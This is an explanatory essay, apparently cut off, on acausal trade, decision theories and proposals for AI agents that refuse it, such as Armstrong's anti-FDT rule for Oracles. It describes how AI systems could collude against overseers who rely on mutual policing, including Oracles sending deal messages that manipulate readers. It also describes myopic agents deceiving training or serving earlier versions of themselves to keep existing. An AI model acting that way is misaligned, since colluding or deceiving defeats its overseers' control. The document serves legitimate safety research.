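# Designing Agents That Refuse Acausal Trade, and What Zero-Knowledge Proofs Could Add

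## Acausal trade and the decision rules that permit it

Acausal trade is an exchange between two agents that have no causal contact, so they cannot send each other messages or reward or punish each other. Each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do likewise. They might be too far apart for light ever to travel between them, or in separate branches of a quantum multiverse. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade*, a wiki entry on the online forum where much of the discussion takes place, adds that neither agent needs direct evidence that the other exists, and each may only surmise it.

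The idea grew out of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to play a single letter, C or D, against all the others. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected (Hofstadter, 1985, *Sanity and Survival*). He argued that if reasoning leads to an answer, it leads every good reasoner to the same answer, so the only outcomes worth comparing are all C and all D. He called this superrationality. Most of his friends didn't share this view; fourteen defected and got $43 each, and the six who cooperated got $15 each.

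Superrationality depends on similarity between agents. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts with exact copies, who cannot choose differently in the same situation, then considers near-copies who differ in some childhood memory or in their skill at basketball. Their choices remain strongly correlated as long as the differences don't affect their reasoning. Acausal trade requires less similarity, since the partners may have different designs and goals, provided that each can predict the other.

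In at least one setting, prediction alone is provably enough for cooperation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes games in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program called FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other if each can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. FairBot doesn't check whether its opponent is a copy of itself, and a defector can't exploit it.

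Ordinary trade needs contact between the parties, who talk, exchange goods, and can retaliate or damage a cheater's reputation. Agents in different universes can do none of this, which is why Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes their position as a collective prisoner's dilemma. All of them could gain if each pursued a mixture of everyone's goals, but no one can enforce the bargain.

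### The staples and paperclips game

A game invented by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes the problem small enough to compute. Armstrong (2015), in *Acausal trade barriers*, imagines two AI systems with no causal connection. Clippy values paperclips, at one unit of utility apiece, and Stapley values staples in the same way. An agent that cooperates makes ten of the item it doesn't care about. An agent that defects makes one of the item it does care about. Counted in paperclips, Clippy's payoffs are:

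| | Stapley cooperates | Stapley defects |
|---|---|---|
| Clippy cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| Clippy defects | 11 | 1 |

The 11 is the ten paperclips from Stapley plus the one Clippy makes for itself. Stapley's table is the mirror image, in staples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the dilemma by payoffs in this order (11 > 10 > 1 > 0). A player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone.

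Armstrong also stipulates that both agents know all this and that they are identical apart from their locations and goals. These generous assumptions place the game nearer to Hofstadter's near-copies than to a deal between strangers. Armstrong acknowledges this, saying that acausal trade still confuses him and that he has replaced it with a problem he understands better. When a commenter objected that staples and paperclips would never draw on perfectly matched resources, he answered that he had assumed the symmetry to get a trade he could model. The agents still have a reason to trade, because they want different things and each is better placed to supply what the other wants.

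### What each decision rule does

Whether Clippy cooperates depends on how it evaluates its options. The four rules that matter here share one recipe. For each act, take every possible outcome, multiply its utility by its probability if the agent acts that way, and add up. Then pick the act with the highest total:

EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o if a) × U(o)

The "if" can have several meanings, and the decision rules differ in which one they use. Conditional probability gives it one natural meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains.

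Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about:

EU(a) = E[U | do(A = a), x]

Here E is an expected value and x is whatever the agent has observed. The expression do(A = a) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. It means that we set the act to a in the model, update everything the act causes, and leave the rest alone. Clippy's act causes nothing on Stapley's side, so if Clippy gives probability p to Stapley's cooperating, that p is the same whichever act Clippy considers. Cooperating is worth 10p and defecting is worth 10p + 1, so Clippy defects. Stapley reasons the same way, and each gets 1 instead of the 10 it would have had if both had cooperated.

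In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) run this calculation with smaller payoffs (2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 and 0 when the players differ). If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p on average and defecting yields 2p + 1. They think defecting against an exact copy is a mistake, but many decision theorists consider it rational. Under CDT, Clippy will defect even if it is sure that Stapley will match its choice, because it can't cause Stapley to do anything.

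Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the act as a piece of news:

EU(a) = E[U | A = a, x]

Stapley cooperates with probability q given that Clippy cooperates, and with probability r given that Clippy defects. Cooperating is worth 10q to Clippy and defecting is worth 10r + 1, so Clippy cooperates whenever q exceeds r by more than 0.1. For perfect copies, q is 1 and r is 0, so cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 1. But the copies can be far from perfect. If Stapley is equally likely to match Clippy's choice whether Clippy cooperates or defects, the break-even probability of a match is 55%, only slightly above chance. Making the two agents less alike would therefore stop this trade only if it removed nearly all of the correlation between them. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, the break-even probability is 75%, but the opponent in their own example matches 90% of the time,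 which is still well above it.

Language models sometimes do this arithmetic when told how similar their opponent is. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes a transcript in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with similarity set at 80%, compares an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting and cooperates. In another transcript at 80%, the same model reasons causally that defection is the dominant strategy for both players, so both will defect. A third transcript ends with the same conclusion at 100% similarity. A given system may therefore not have a single decision rule.

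EDT's cooperation is fragile because it depends on the agent's uncertainty. In Oesterheld's example, a postal worker who has watched Hofstadter's games for years can tell each player, almost infallibly, what the others will do. Once a player has that forecast, her own choice gives her hardly any further evidence about the others, so an EDT agent defects, even if the forecast is that everyone else will cooperate. An extreme prior has a similar effect. An EDT agent that is already certain it will defect cannot evaluate cooperating, because probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, count this against EDT because a suitable prior can make such an agent do anything at all.

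Their alternative, functional decision theory (FDT), keeps the intervention of CDT and moves it from the physical act to the algorithm behind the act:

EU(a) = E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's decision function, given its beliefs P, a graph G of what depends on what, and its observations x. Setting that output changes everything that computes the same function, wherever it is. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe both return 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. If Stapley runs Clippy's decision function, an output of "cooperate" is worth 10 and an output of "defect" is worth 1, so Clippy cooperates.

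FDT and EDT give the same result for Clippy, but they differ on which correlations should affect a decision. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion both causes cancer and makes people want to smoke. An EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion isn't computing anyone's decision. An FDT agent therefore has fewer potential trading partners, since it responds to a predictor or a copy but ignores a bare statistical association.

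The theory's weak point is its graph of what depends subjunctively on what, which nobody has a general method for constructing. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Clippy and Stapley illustrate the difficulty. Because their goals differ, they give the function different inputs, and the output "make what the other one values" means staples for Clippy and paperclips for Stapley. Somebody has to decide that these are the same computation with the labels swapped, which Armstrong does by stipulation.

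*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a similar choice for twins with the same source code. A CDT agent takes a physical reading of its situation, in which changing its policy means changing what the code compiles to on its own machine, so the twin stays as it was. An FDT agent takes a logical reading, in which changing its policy means changing how the code compiles everywhere, so the twin changes too. Neither reading follows from the facts about the machines, so a designer can build in either one.

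Updateless decision theory (UDT) came earlier. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked what follows, logically, from a program's returning one output and not another. Every program that calls it behaves differently, and so does any program whose output bears a logical relation to its own, even one that merely returns its first bit. On that account a Stapley with swapped labels plausibly qualifies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule in a later form, which scores whole policies:

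EU(f) = sum over world-histories E of M(f, E) × U(E)

A policy f maps every possible input to an output, and M(f, E) is the probability of the history E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best policy f* before it looks at its input, then returns the output that f* assigns to that input. Clippy has no input to respond to, so its options are again worth 10 and 1.

UDT and EDT differ once Oesterheld's postal worker is added to the case. A UDT Clippy scores the policy "cooperate whatever the forecast says" before it hears the forecast. If Stapley follows the same policy, an accurate forecast will be that Stapley cooperates, and the policy earns 10. A UDT agent therefore still trades after receiving information that would stop an EDT agent from trading. Oesterheld explains this in terms of precommitment. If everyone has resolved in advance to ignore a pessimistic forecast, it can no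 longer be self-fulfilling. FDT gives the same result as UDT here, at least as MacDermott and colleagues formalise it, because their version doesn't condition on observations either.

Armstrong's game assumes another rule in this family, one he devised himself. *Anthropic Decision Theory*, his technical report, presents it as the version of UDT and FDT for agents who must reason about their own place in the world. The rule is based on what he calls "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how one's own decision relates to another agent's that are true if the agents believe them. Two agents that believe in the link both cooperate, which makes the link real, while two that ignore it both defect, and each has then made the best reply to what the other did.

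Treutlein notes that agents using some variants of CDT also cooperate with an identical agent, so using CDT does not guarantee that an agent will refuse acausal trade.

### Why some authors want agents that refuse

Clippy and Stapley are better off for cooperating, and some authors think acausal trade would be good in general, but it is a problem for anyone relying on the two to defect. Several safety proposals have AI systems police one another and hope that mutual defection will keep each of them honest. MacDermott and colleagues warn that agents with the right decision rule could escape that equilibrium and collude against their overseers. Armstrong shared this concern because many of his ideas for controlling AI need systems that are antagonistic to each other, at least hypothetically. Extortion is another reason to design agents that refuse acausal trade. Soares and Fallenstein describe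 a researcher who can predict an agent from its source code and demands $100 million from it, timing the demand so that refusing would be evidence of a ruinous scandal. An EDT agent pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent the scandal. The demand is a causal message, so this isn't acausal trade proper, but the agent has the same weakness of basing its choice on what that choice indicates. A third reason is the possibility of simulating agents, which run a copy of another agent and its surroundings. If an AI system can't tell whether it is the original or such a copy, whoever runs the copies could reward them for some behaviour, and the original, reasoning just as they do, might adopt that behaviour in the real world.

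### What a trade needs

An exclusion is any change to an agent that is meant to make it refuse acausal trades. Such a trade requires several conditions to hold at once, and an exclusion could act on any of them.

1. *A belief that the partner may exist.* Clippy need not be sure. If Stapley is a perfect match but exists only with probability e, cooperating is worth 10e and defecting is worth 1, so anything above one chance in ten is enough. LessWrong's entry suggests that a superintelligence could reach such a belief from its armchair: intelligence helps with most goals, so other superintelligences probably exist. An exclusion could alter what the agent believes about its partners or about its own situation.

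2. *Some ability to predict the partner.* The entry lists several routes. An agent might know its partner's source code, or resemble it closely enough to use itself as a model, or simulate it. It might also get by with the bare knowledge that the partner is a powerful optimiser with a certain goal. This last route is a problem for any exclusion that works by secrecy, because it needs no private information about the partner's code.

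3. *A choice that depends on the prediction.* If Stapley cooperates no matter what, Clippy does best to defect and collect 11. If Stapley defects no matter what, Clippy has nothing to buy. The usual objection to acausal trade, that a sensible agent would let the other side commit and then cheat at the last moment, fails for this reason when the prediction is good: the partner foresees the cheating and never cooperates. Changes to the decision rule act on this condition. If they succeed, and the partner can tell, the partner has no reason to make an offer.

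4. *Something to offer.* Each side must be able to do something the other values more than it costs. LessWrong's own example has one agent whose goal needs time and another whose goal needs space. Each might find itself in a universe rich in the resource it can hardly use, and could run the other's algorithm there. A large gap in power spoils this, since the weaker side may have nothing that repays the stronger. An exclusion could limit what the agent is able to give away.

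5. *A goal the partner can serve.* Oesterheld's preconditions include caring about consequences, caring about what happens in distant parts of the multiverse, and having values that others can work out. An agent that wants only the paperclips in its own room can't receive payment from anywhere else. Armstrong's first proposal for an exclusion works on the goal, by altering the utility function so that a partner's favours add nothing.

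In a world with only Clippy and Stapley, removing any one of these should end the deal. With many agents, this is less clear. Oesterheld argues that superrational cooperation doesn't need reciprocity between any particular pair. An agent may have reason to help one that can never help it back, because its choice correlates with the choices of other agents that can help it. Excluding a single named partner could therefore leave the wider arrangement in place.

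## The tests a refusing agent must pass, and how causal decision theory does on them

*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), a forum post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and a coauthor, contains a list of what an agent that refuses acausal trade should do, which is useful for comparing designs. The post is about myopic agents, which care only about their reward in the current episode, or run of a task. Hubinger and his coauthor hoped that a myopic agent wouldn't deceive the people training it, because deception can mean giving up reward now to get more later. They found exceptions, several of which involve acausal trade or something close to it.

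### The button game

In their example, an agent can press a button or refrain. Pressing gives it +1 in its own episode and gives the agent in the next episode −10. They want an agent that presses, since one that refrains gives up reward now for the sake of later reward, as a deceptive system would. A myopic agent seems certain to press, because a different agent receives the −10.

But the agent has a predecessor, which had the same button. Its total reward therefore depends on two choices:

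| | Predecessor refrained | Predecessor pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refrains | 0 | −10 |
| Agent presses | +1 | −9 |

Pressing adds 1 whatever the predecessor did. But if every agent presses, each ends up with −9, and if every agent refrains, each ends up with 0. So an agent that cares only about its own episode is still 9 better off if all refrain than if all press. Hubinger and his coauthor imagine the agent at time T striking a deal to refrain if and only if the agent at T−1 refrains. The two can't negotiate, since the earlier episode is over. But the agent at T can reason that its predecessor thinks as it does, so if it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too. This gives it a reason to refrain even if it doesn't care about its successor.

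Adding 10 to every number in the table gives Clippy's payoffs in Armstrong's game, which are 10, 0, 11 and 1. Adding a constant doesn't change what any of the decision rules recommends, so the earlier results carry over. A CDT agent presses, and an EDT agent refrains if it thinks the probability that its predecessor's choice matches its own is above 55%. The games differ in that Clippy and Stapley help each other, while each agent in the button game benefits from the one before it and helps the one after it. An agent that knew it was in the first episode would press, because it would have no predecessor to benefit from.

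The post suggests two things that might take the place of the 10 points for a real AI system. One is continuing to exist in its present form, since training may heavily alter a system that fails to deceive. The other is deployment, which any given agent is unlikely to reach but might value enormously.

### The five requirements

The authors' diagnosis is that agents like these are "too smart", and they propose looking for a "dumb decision theory". An agent that follows it should:

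1. always defect against copies of itself in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem;
2. always try to cheat on acausal trades, by posing as an agent that accepts and then reneging, and be unable to precommit;
3. never reason about uncertainty over who or where it is, and always think that it knows;
4. never accept a counterfactual mugging;
5. never turn itself into an agent that lacks these traits, and never create one.

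Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, involves two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

If the predictor never errs, an EDT agent compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, and takes one. A CDT agent reasons that the million is either there or not. If the probability that it's there is p, one box is worth $1,000,000p and both are worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so the agent takes both. The two agents still disagree when the predictor is mediocre. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works through a version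 in which the predictor is right 75% of the time, so taking one box is worth $750,000 on average and taking both is worth $251,000. Accuracy would have to fall to about 50.05% before the two choices were worth the same.

Newcomb's problem is one of the tests because it is half of an acausal trade. The agent gives up a small sum, a thousand dollars, because another party has predicted that it would and has rewarded it for that. The predictor doesn't want the thousand dollars, so it doesn't matter whether the two parties resemble each other or what each of them values. The problem tests only whether the agent lets an accurate prediction of its choice affect that choice.

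### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a bargain with Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this after the coin has landed tails, and the game will never be repeated.

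Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and being the kind that refuses is worth nothing. After the toss, paying just costs $100. The $10,000 belongs to a course of events that didn't happen.

EDT and UDT both cooperate with copies, but they disagree about counterfactual mugging. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT refuse to pay and UDT pays. An EDT agent has already seen the coin land tails, so paying is evidence only that it will be $100 poorer. A UDT agent chooses its policy as if the coin had not yet been tossed. Like Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging tests whether an agent responds to being predicted, but it also tests whether the agent keeps a bargain after learning that it can no longer gain from it. A designer who ran only the mugging test would approve an EDT agent that trades with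 its copies.

The requirement also explicitly covers cases without a mugger, such as a poker game that LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging credits to the researcher Scott Garrabrant. Player A receives a high or a low card with equal chances, and may show it. Player B then states a probability p that the card is high, and B's payoffs reward honesty. A loses p² dollars. If A shows a low card, p is zero and A loses nothing. But if A is known to show every low card, then hiding a card reveals that it is high, and A loses a full dollar. That policy costs A 50 cents a game on average. Never showing a card keeps p at one half and costs 25 cents a game. A UDT agent therefore hides its low card, accepting a loss it could have avoided, because this policy reduces what it would have lost with a high card. An agent that meets the requirement shows the low card every time.

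*Open Problems with Myopia* has its own version of the test, with two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the agent +1. DEFERENCE gives the agent -1 and the previous episode's agent +10. An agent that finds itself existing has an obvious reason to press STOP, but its predecessor may be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, in which case pressing DEFERENCE improves its chances. The paper adds that the predecessor might not need a simulation, since it could work out by reasoning alone what its successor would do. It also raises the concern that a deployed model might serve the values of earlier versions of itself because it suspects it wouldn't exist otherwise.

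### How CDT scores

Hubinger and his coauthor find that CDT satisfies the requirements about copies and Newcomb's problem, about cheating, and about muggings. They say it might satisfy the one about uncertainty and violates the one about self-modification. Most of these verdicts are conditional.

CDT defects against copies of itself and takes both boxes because it treats the other party's choice as fixed. But Treutlein observes that some variants of CDT cooperate with an identical agent, so an agent that uses CDT won't necessarily pass these tests.

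A causal decision theory agent also cheats, as Clippy does. The requirement to pose as an agent that accepts is harder to apply, because an accurate predictor can't be fooled, so meeting the requirement amounts to having no deal. If the predictor is poor, the agent receives the partner's contribution and gives nothing in return.

It is less clear that CDT meets the requirement of being unable to precommit. A CDT agent can't bind itself just by resolving to do something, because it will reconsider when the time comes, but it can bind itself with outside help. Nesov mentions a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request. After signing, a CDT agent facing tails pays $100 to avoid losing $1,000. If it learns of the game early enough for signing to influence Omega's prediction, it has a causal reason to sign, worth $4,950. CDT therefore meets the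 requirement only if "unable to precommit" means unable to do so by willpower. A CDT agent will also adapt to another agent's commitment if it learns of it, and a partner can exploit that.

The same contract limits CDT's success with muggings. A CDT agent refuses when Omega takes it by surprise, because paying can't cause the coin to have landed heads, but it doesn't refuse if it has had the chance to prepare. It can also prepare by rewriting its own decision procedure, which is why CDT fails the requirement about self-modification. The authors note that CDT does worse than UDT or FDT on many decision problems, so a CDT agent has a reason to stop using CDT.

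The remaining test is uncertainty about who or where the agent is. CDT can't pass or fail this by itself, because it takes the agent's beliefs as given. "Might" is therefore a fair verdict, but the same uncertainty also affects the other verdicts. If Newcomb's predictor works by simulating the agent, a CDT agent that gives even odds to being the simulation takes one box, since a simulated choice does cause the million to go into the box. Cooper and colleagues calculate that one-boxing then has an expected advantage of $499,500. Likewise, an agent that might be inside Omega's simulation can have a causal reason to hand over the $100, if it cares what the real agent receives. CDT's refusals in both problems therefore depend on the agent being confident that it is the real one.

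Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and researcher, objected to the wording of this requirement in a comment on *Open Problems with Myopia*. He pointed out that it isn't enough for an agent to always think it knows who it is, because it could think it knows that it's in a simulation. The designers need something closer to a belief that the agent is on an original planet, where life arose naturally, and that no intelligence helped produce the humans who built it, apart from the ordinary contributions of parents, governments and so on. Kokotajlo called this a fairly specific belief and doubted that anyone could yet shape an AI system's beliefs so precisely. He guessed that making an agent meet the whole list would be about as hard as aligning it.

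He seems right about the wording, since the requirement asks only for certainty. An agent that is certain it lives in a simulation meets the requirement, yet has every reason to do whatever it thinks the simulating agent rewards. An agent that assigns a one-in-a-million chance to being simulated fails the requirement, yet still takes both of Newcomb's boxes. The agent's choice depends on which belief it holds and how much weight that belief carries in the decision.

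### What the list forbids

Even with better wording, the list might forbid too much, so it leaves room for promises that reputation, contracts or future dealings enforce. A commenter on Nesov's post describes a neighbour, Bob, who spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 draw. The ticket loses, and Bob wants his $100 back. Another commenter agrees that you owe it to him. This looks much like paying Omega, since the gamble was a good one when Bob took it and you gain nothing from the ticket now. A third commenter points out that the cases differ because you have a lasting relationship with Bob, and the $100 is an investment in it. A CDT agent can repay Bob on those grounds.

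An agent that follows causal decision theory won't keep a promise that nothing enforces, even a harmless one made face to face. A standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert. A driver will take him to town if he will pay on arrival, and she is good at telling whether people mean what they say. Once in town, he would gain nothing by paying, so unless he can precommit, she sees that he won't pay and drives on, even though he would gladly have paid to be rescued. The story involves no acausal trade, and the deal would have hurt nobody.

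The demand to defect against copies is just as broad. Suppose that several copies of an AI system share a computer, and each can finish slightly sooner by taking memory that the others need much more. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and copies that meet the list's demands will take the memory. Their operators could give each copy a causal reason for restraint by setting quotas, but they'd have to foresee the problem. A narrower rule would forbid only harmful cooperation among copies. Somebody would then have to define harm, and a dumb decision theory was appealing partly because it seemed to avoid such questions.

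### Offers and threats

The list doesn't separate trade from extortion either. Counterfactual mugging is more like a trade, despite its name, because before the toss an agent that would pay expects to gain $4,950 from Omega's existence. Extortion leaves its victim worse off than if the extortionist had never turned up. Suppose that Stapley will destroy ten of Clippy's paperclips unless it predicts that Clippy will make some staples, which would leave Clippy with one paperclip fewer. If Clippy gives in, it ends up with fewer paperclips than it would have had without Stapley. A designer might reasonably want an agent that accepts Omega's bargain and refuses Stapley's, but an agent that meets the list refuses both.

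And the protection covers only threats that work through prediction. If an extortionist can see whether Clippy pays, and will certainly carry out the threat if it doesn't, then paying causes the paperclips to survive. A CDT agent therefore pays whenever it would lose less by paying than from the harm.

Amending the list to permit trade but forbid extortion would require a baseline for what counts as being left alone, and the payoffs don't contain one. In the button game, a predecessor that refrains leaves the agent alone and one that presses takes away 10 points, so their bargain looks like a pact not to hurt each other. In Armstrong's game, a partner that cooperates hands over ten paperclips and one that defects hands over none, which looks like an exchange of gifts. But the two payoff tables are identical except that every entry in Armstrong's is 10 higher, so an agent that maximises expected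 utility will treat them identically. To distinguish a gift from a decision not to do harm, the agent needs another fact, such as what the other party would have done if there had been nobody to influence.

### Behaviour or reasoning

Some requirements describe what the agent does, such as taking both boxes or showing a low card, while the one about uncertainty describes how it thinks. An agent can meet either kind without meeting the other, as the button game illustrates. An agent that presses might be following CDT, but it might also be an EDT agent that already knows what its predecessor did, or an agent that trades acausally whenever it isn't being watched. An agent that refrains might be trading, or it might just have the goal of not pressing buttons, which Hubinger and his coauthor point out is a perfectly myopic goal. They add that every sequence of actions fits some myopic utility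 function.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi and Johannes, 2023) raises this problem for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. A myopic oracle that follows CDT has no incentive to use one answer to influence the outcome of another, but a myopic oracle that follows an acausal rule does. It might give an answer that looks worse on its own, because doing so indicates that its past and future instances are also giving answers that make one another's predictions come true. In training on historical data, where no answer can affect an outcome, the two oracles would behave identically. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce the causal kind by default, but good results on historical data wouldn't show that it had.

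Checking a rule about reasoning would require looking inside the agent, and the rule would need careful wording. Taken literally, a ban on reasoning about acausal trade would stop an AI system from explaining the subject to a student or predicting what an FDT agent will do. A CDT agent can do both and still defect. The designers want to stop the agent from choosing an act because of what the act implies about agents it can't affect. That target is more exact than the five requirements, but it still doesn't specify which implications count. For example, an agent that uses its own past behaviour to predict a rival also treats itself as evidence about another agent, but it isn't trading.

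The ban on creating agents without these traits is ambiguous in all the same ways, because an agent can't avoid building something it can't recognise. It is also unclear what counts as creating an agent. An AI system that writes software for other people will contribute code to agents of all kinds, and it is unclear from the list whether a suggestion, a bug fix or a whole training run would break the rule.

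## Answering deals with a default action: the anti-FDT agent

CDT agents refused in the games so far because refusing gave them a better outcome whatever the other party did. In December 2019 Armstrong described a game in which neither option is best in every case. A CDT agent will join a deal in this game if its partner has committed to it first. To prevent this, he proposed a decision rule he called the anti-FDT agent, or AFDT.

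### The two-message game

The players are Oracles, which only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) expect most Oracles to have a motive for manipulating the people who read their answers. One precaution is to reward an Oracle only for answers that nobody reads. With a small probability e, a random device erases the message before anyone sees it, and an automatic process scores it later. If people do read the message, the Oracle gets no reward, so it can't gain any by influencing them.

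This may work for one Oracle, but two of them can help each other. Each can send an honest message x or a deal message y. Reading y from one Oracle leads people to bring about a future that is worse for them but in which y is the best-scoring answer for the other Oracle. Each Oracle therefore helps the other when it can't earn anything itself, and is helped when it can. Neither knows in advance whether the device will erase its message, so each must send the same one either way.

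Armstrong states the game in general terms, but some invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose that e is 0.01. An honest message scores 0.5 if nobody has read a deal message from the partner, and 0 if somebody has. A deal message scores 1 if somebody has read the partner's deal message, and 0 otherwise. In the cases that count, where the device has erased the agent's own message, the agent can expect:

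| | Partner sends x | Partner sends y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends x | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Agent sends y | 0 | 0.99 |

The 0.005 comes from the one case in a hundred where the device also erases the partner's message, so an honest answer still scores 0.5. Both matching pairs are stable because the agent does best by sending the same message as its partner, whether that is x or y. Both agents prefer the pair in which they send y.

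The deal is stable only if erasure is rare enough. Call G the amount by which y beats x when people read the partner's y, and L the amount by which x beats y when the device erases both messages. The first case has probability 1 − e and the second has probability e, so y is the better reply to y if

G / L > e / (1 − e)

With e at 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.0101, so the deal survives even if the gain is only a fiftieth of the loss. In the example, G is 1 and L is 0.5, so the ratio of gain to loss is 2. The operators would have to erase half of the messages before the agents stopped preferring the deal, and two thirds before it stopped being stable. They would then be discarding most of the answers they had built the Oracles to provide.

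The agents can't communicate before they choose, but their choices interact afterwards, because the partner's message changes the world in which the agent collects its reward. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, compares this with playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy in the next room, whom the agent will interact with after both have decided. He calls the case "fully" acausal if the copy is in another universe and the two never interact. His earlier method for breaking trades, which changes the agent's utility function, works only when the copy is in another universe, but he claims that AFDT works in both cases. Kokotajlo commented that the underlying phenomenon seemed to him to be exactly the same in both.

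### How a committed partner moves a CDT agent

Armstrong grants that two CDT Oracles will not trade with each other. With the numbers above, this depends on what each expects the other to send. A CDT agent that gives probability p to its partner sending y values x at 0.5 − 0.495p and y at 0.99p, so it sends y if p is above about 34%. Two agents that each expect honesty will both be honest, but CDT doesn't supply that expectation, and a partner can change it.

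He assumes the designers control only one of the Oracles, because they would have other remedies if they controlled them all. Somebody else may run the partner with weaker security or a different design. Suppose the agent uses CDT, the partner uses FDT, and each knows the other's source code. The partner commits to sending y. The agent reads the partner's code, sees that it will send y, and sends y too, because that yields 0.99 and an honest reply yields 0.005. The partner also gets 0.99, instead of the 0.5 it would have gotten if both had been honest.

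The partner doesn't need to commit first. Its decision procedure only has to output y whatever the agent does, and the agent has to be able to work this out. This gives an FDT partner a reason to be easy to model.

A CDT agent is poorly equipped to resist because it treats itself differently from other agents. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a forum post that defends a modified FDT, points out that a CDT agent readily believes in predictors of other agents but can't believe in a reliable predictor of itself. In the two-message game, it can predict the partner's y but can't take into account that the partner chose y because the partner foresaw how the agent would respond.

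Armstrong compares this to two extortionists who each want to commit first, when only one can. But he thinks the result is closer to a trade, since both Oracles end up better off than if they had been honest. An Oracle's designers don't need to distinguish trade from extortion, because they want it to refuse both.

Switching the agent to FDT would make things worse. Both Oracles would then be willing to deal, and the only obstacle would be their failure to agree on which of several possible deals to make.

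### The anti-FDT rule

AFDT uses FDT's reasoning for one step and CDT's for the next. The designers pick a default action, written a∅, such as sending a blank message. The agent first supposes that its own algorithm outputs a∅ everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it, and works out how the rest of the world responds. It then holds that response fixed and chooses its own act for its causal effects. In the notation used for CDT and FDT above, the rule scores an act like this:

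EU(a) = E[U | do(AFDT(P, G) = a∅), then do(A = a)]

The agent picks the act with the highest score. The two interventions would contradict each other if they applied to the same things, so their order matters. The first changes the algorithm's output wherever it appears, and the second then changes only what this agent physically does, leaving every copy and prediction at a∅.

The second intervention is the one from CDT, and *Operationalizing FDT* calls the first kind a "logical do-operator" by analogy. A forum commenter discussing a related idea illustrated it with a detailed simulation of the whole world, in which someone steps in whenever anything computes the millionth digit of pi and makes the answer 7. The mathematics books in the simulation would then give 7 too. AFDT does this to its own output, so any process that calculates what the agent will do arrives at the default.

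In the two-message game, with a blank message as the default, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The agent supposes that its algorithm outputs a blank message, so a partner that predicts it will predict a blank.
2. A blank message does nothing for the partner. The partner compares 0.5 for x with 0 for y, and sends x.
3. The agent takes the partner's x as settled. It also compares 0.5 for x with 0 for y, and sends x.

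The agent doesn't send a blank, but this is harmless here because the partner's best reply to x is also x. The partner gains nothing by committing to y if the agent ignores the commitment, since y would earn it 0. The designers must choose a default that no partner would want to reward. If they had chosen y, the same three steps would have ended with both Oracles sending y.

Armstrong also mentions a version with no fixed default, in which the agent first finds the act FDT would recommend and then looks for a better causal reply to the resulting world. He says this doesn't solve the problem of colluding Oracles. FDT recommends y and the partner replies with y, so y is also the best causal choice. This version knowingly reaches only deals that neither side would gain by breaking. It defects in the prisoner's dilemma but cooperates in some other games, and it keeps the two-message deal.

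Two commenters raised similar doubts about the first step. They asked why an agent that supposes it will send a blank message should conclude that the partner knows this. That conclusion follows only if the partner's choice depends on a calculation of what the agent will do, and the agent's model of the world includes that calculation. A partner that can't predict the agent won't respond to the default. It can't make an acausal offer to this agent in particular, but it might still send y for other reasons.

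### When the default is a false belief

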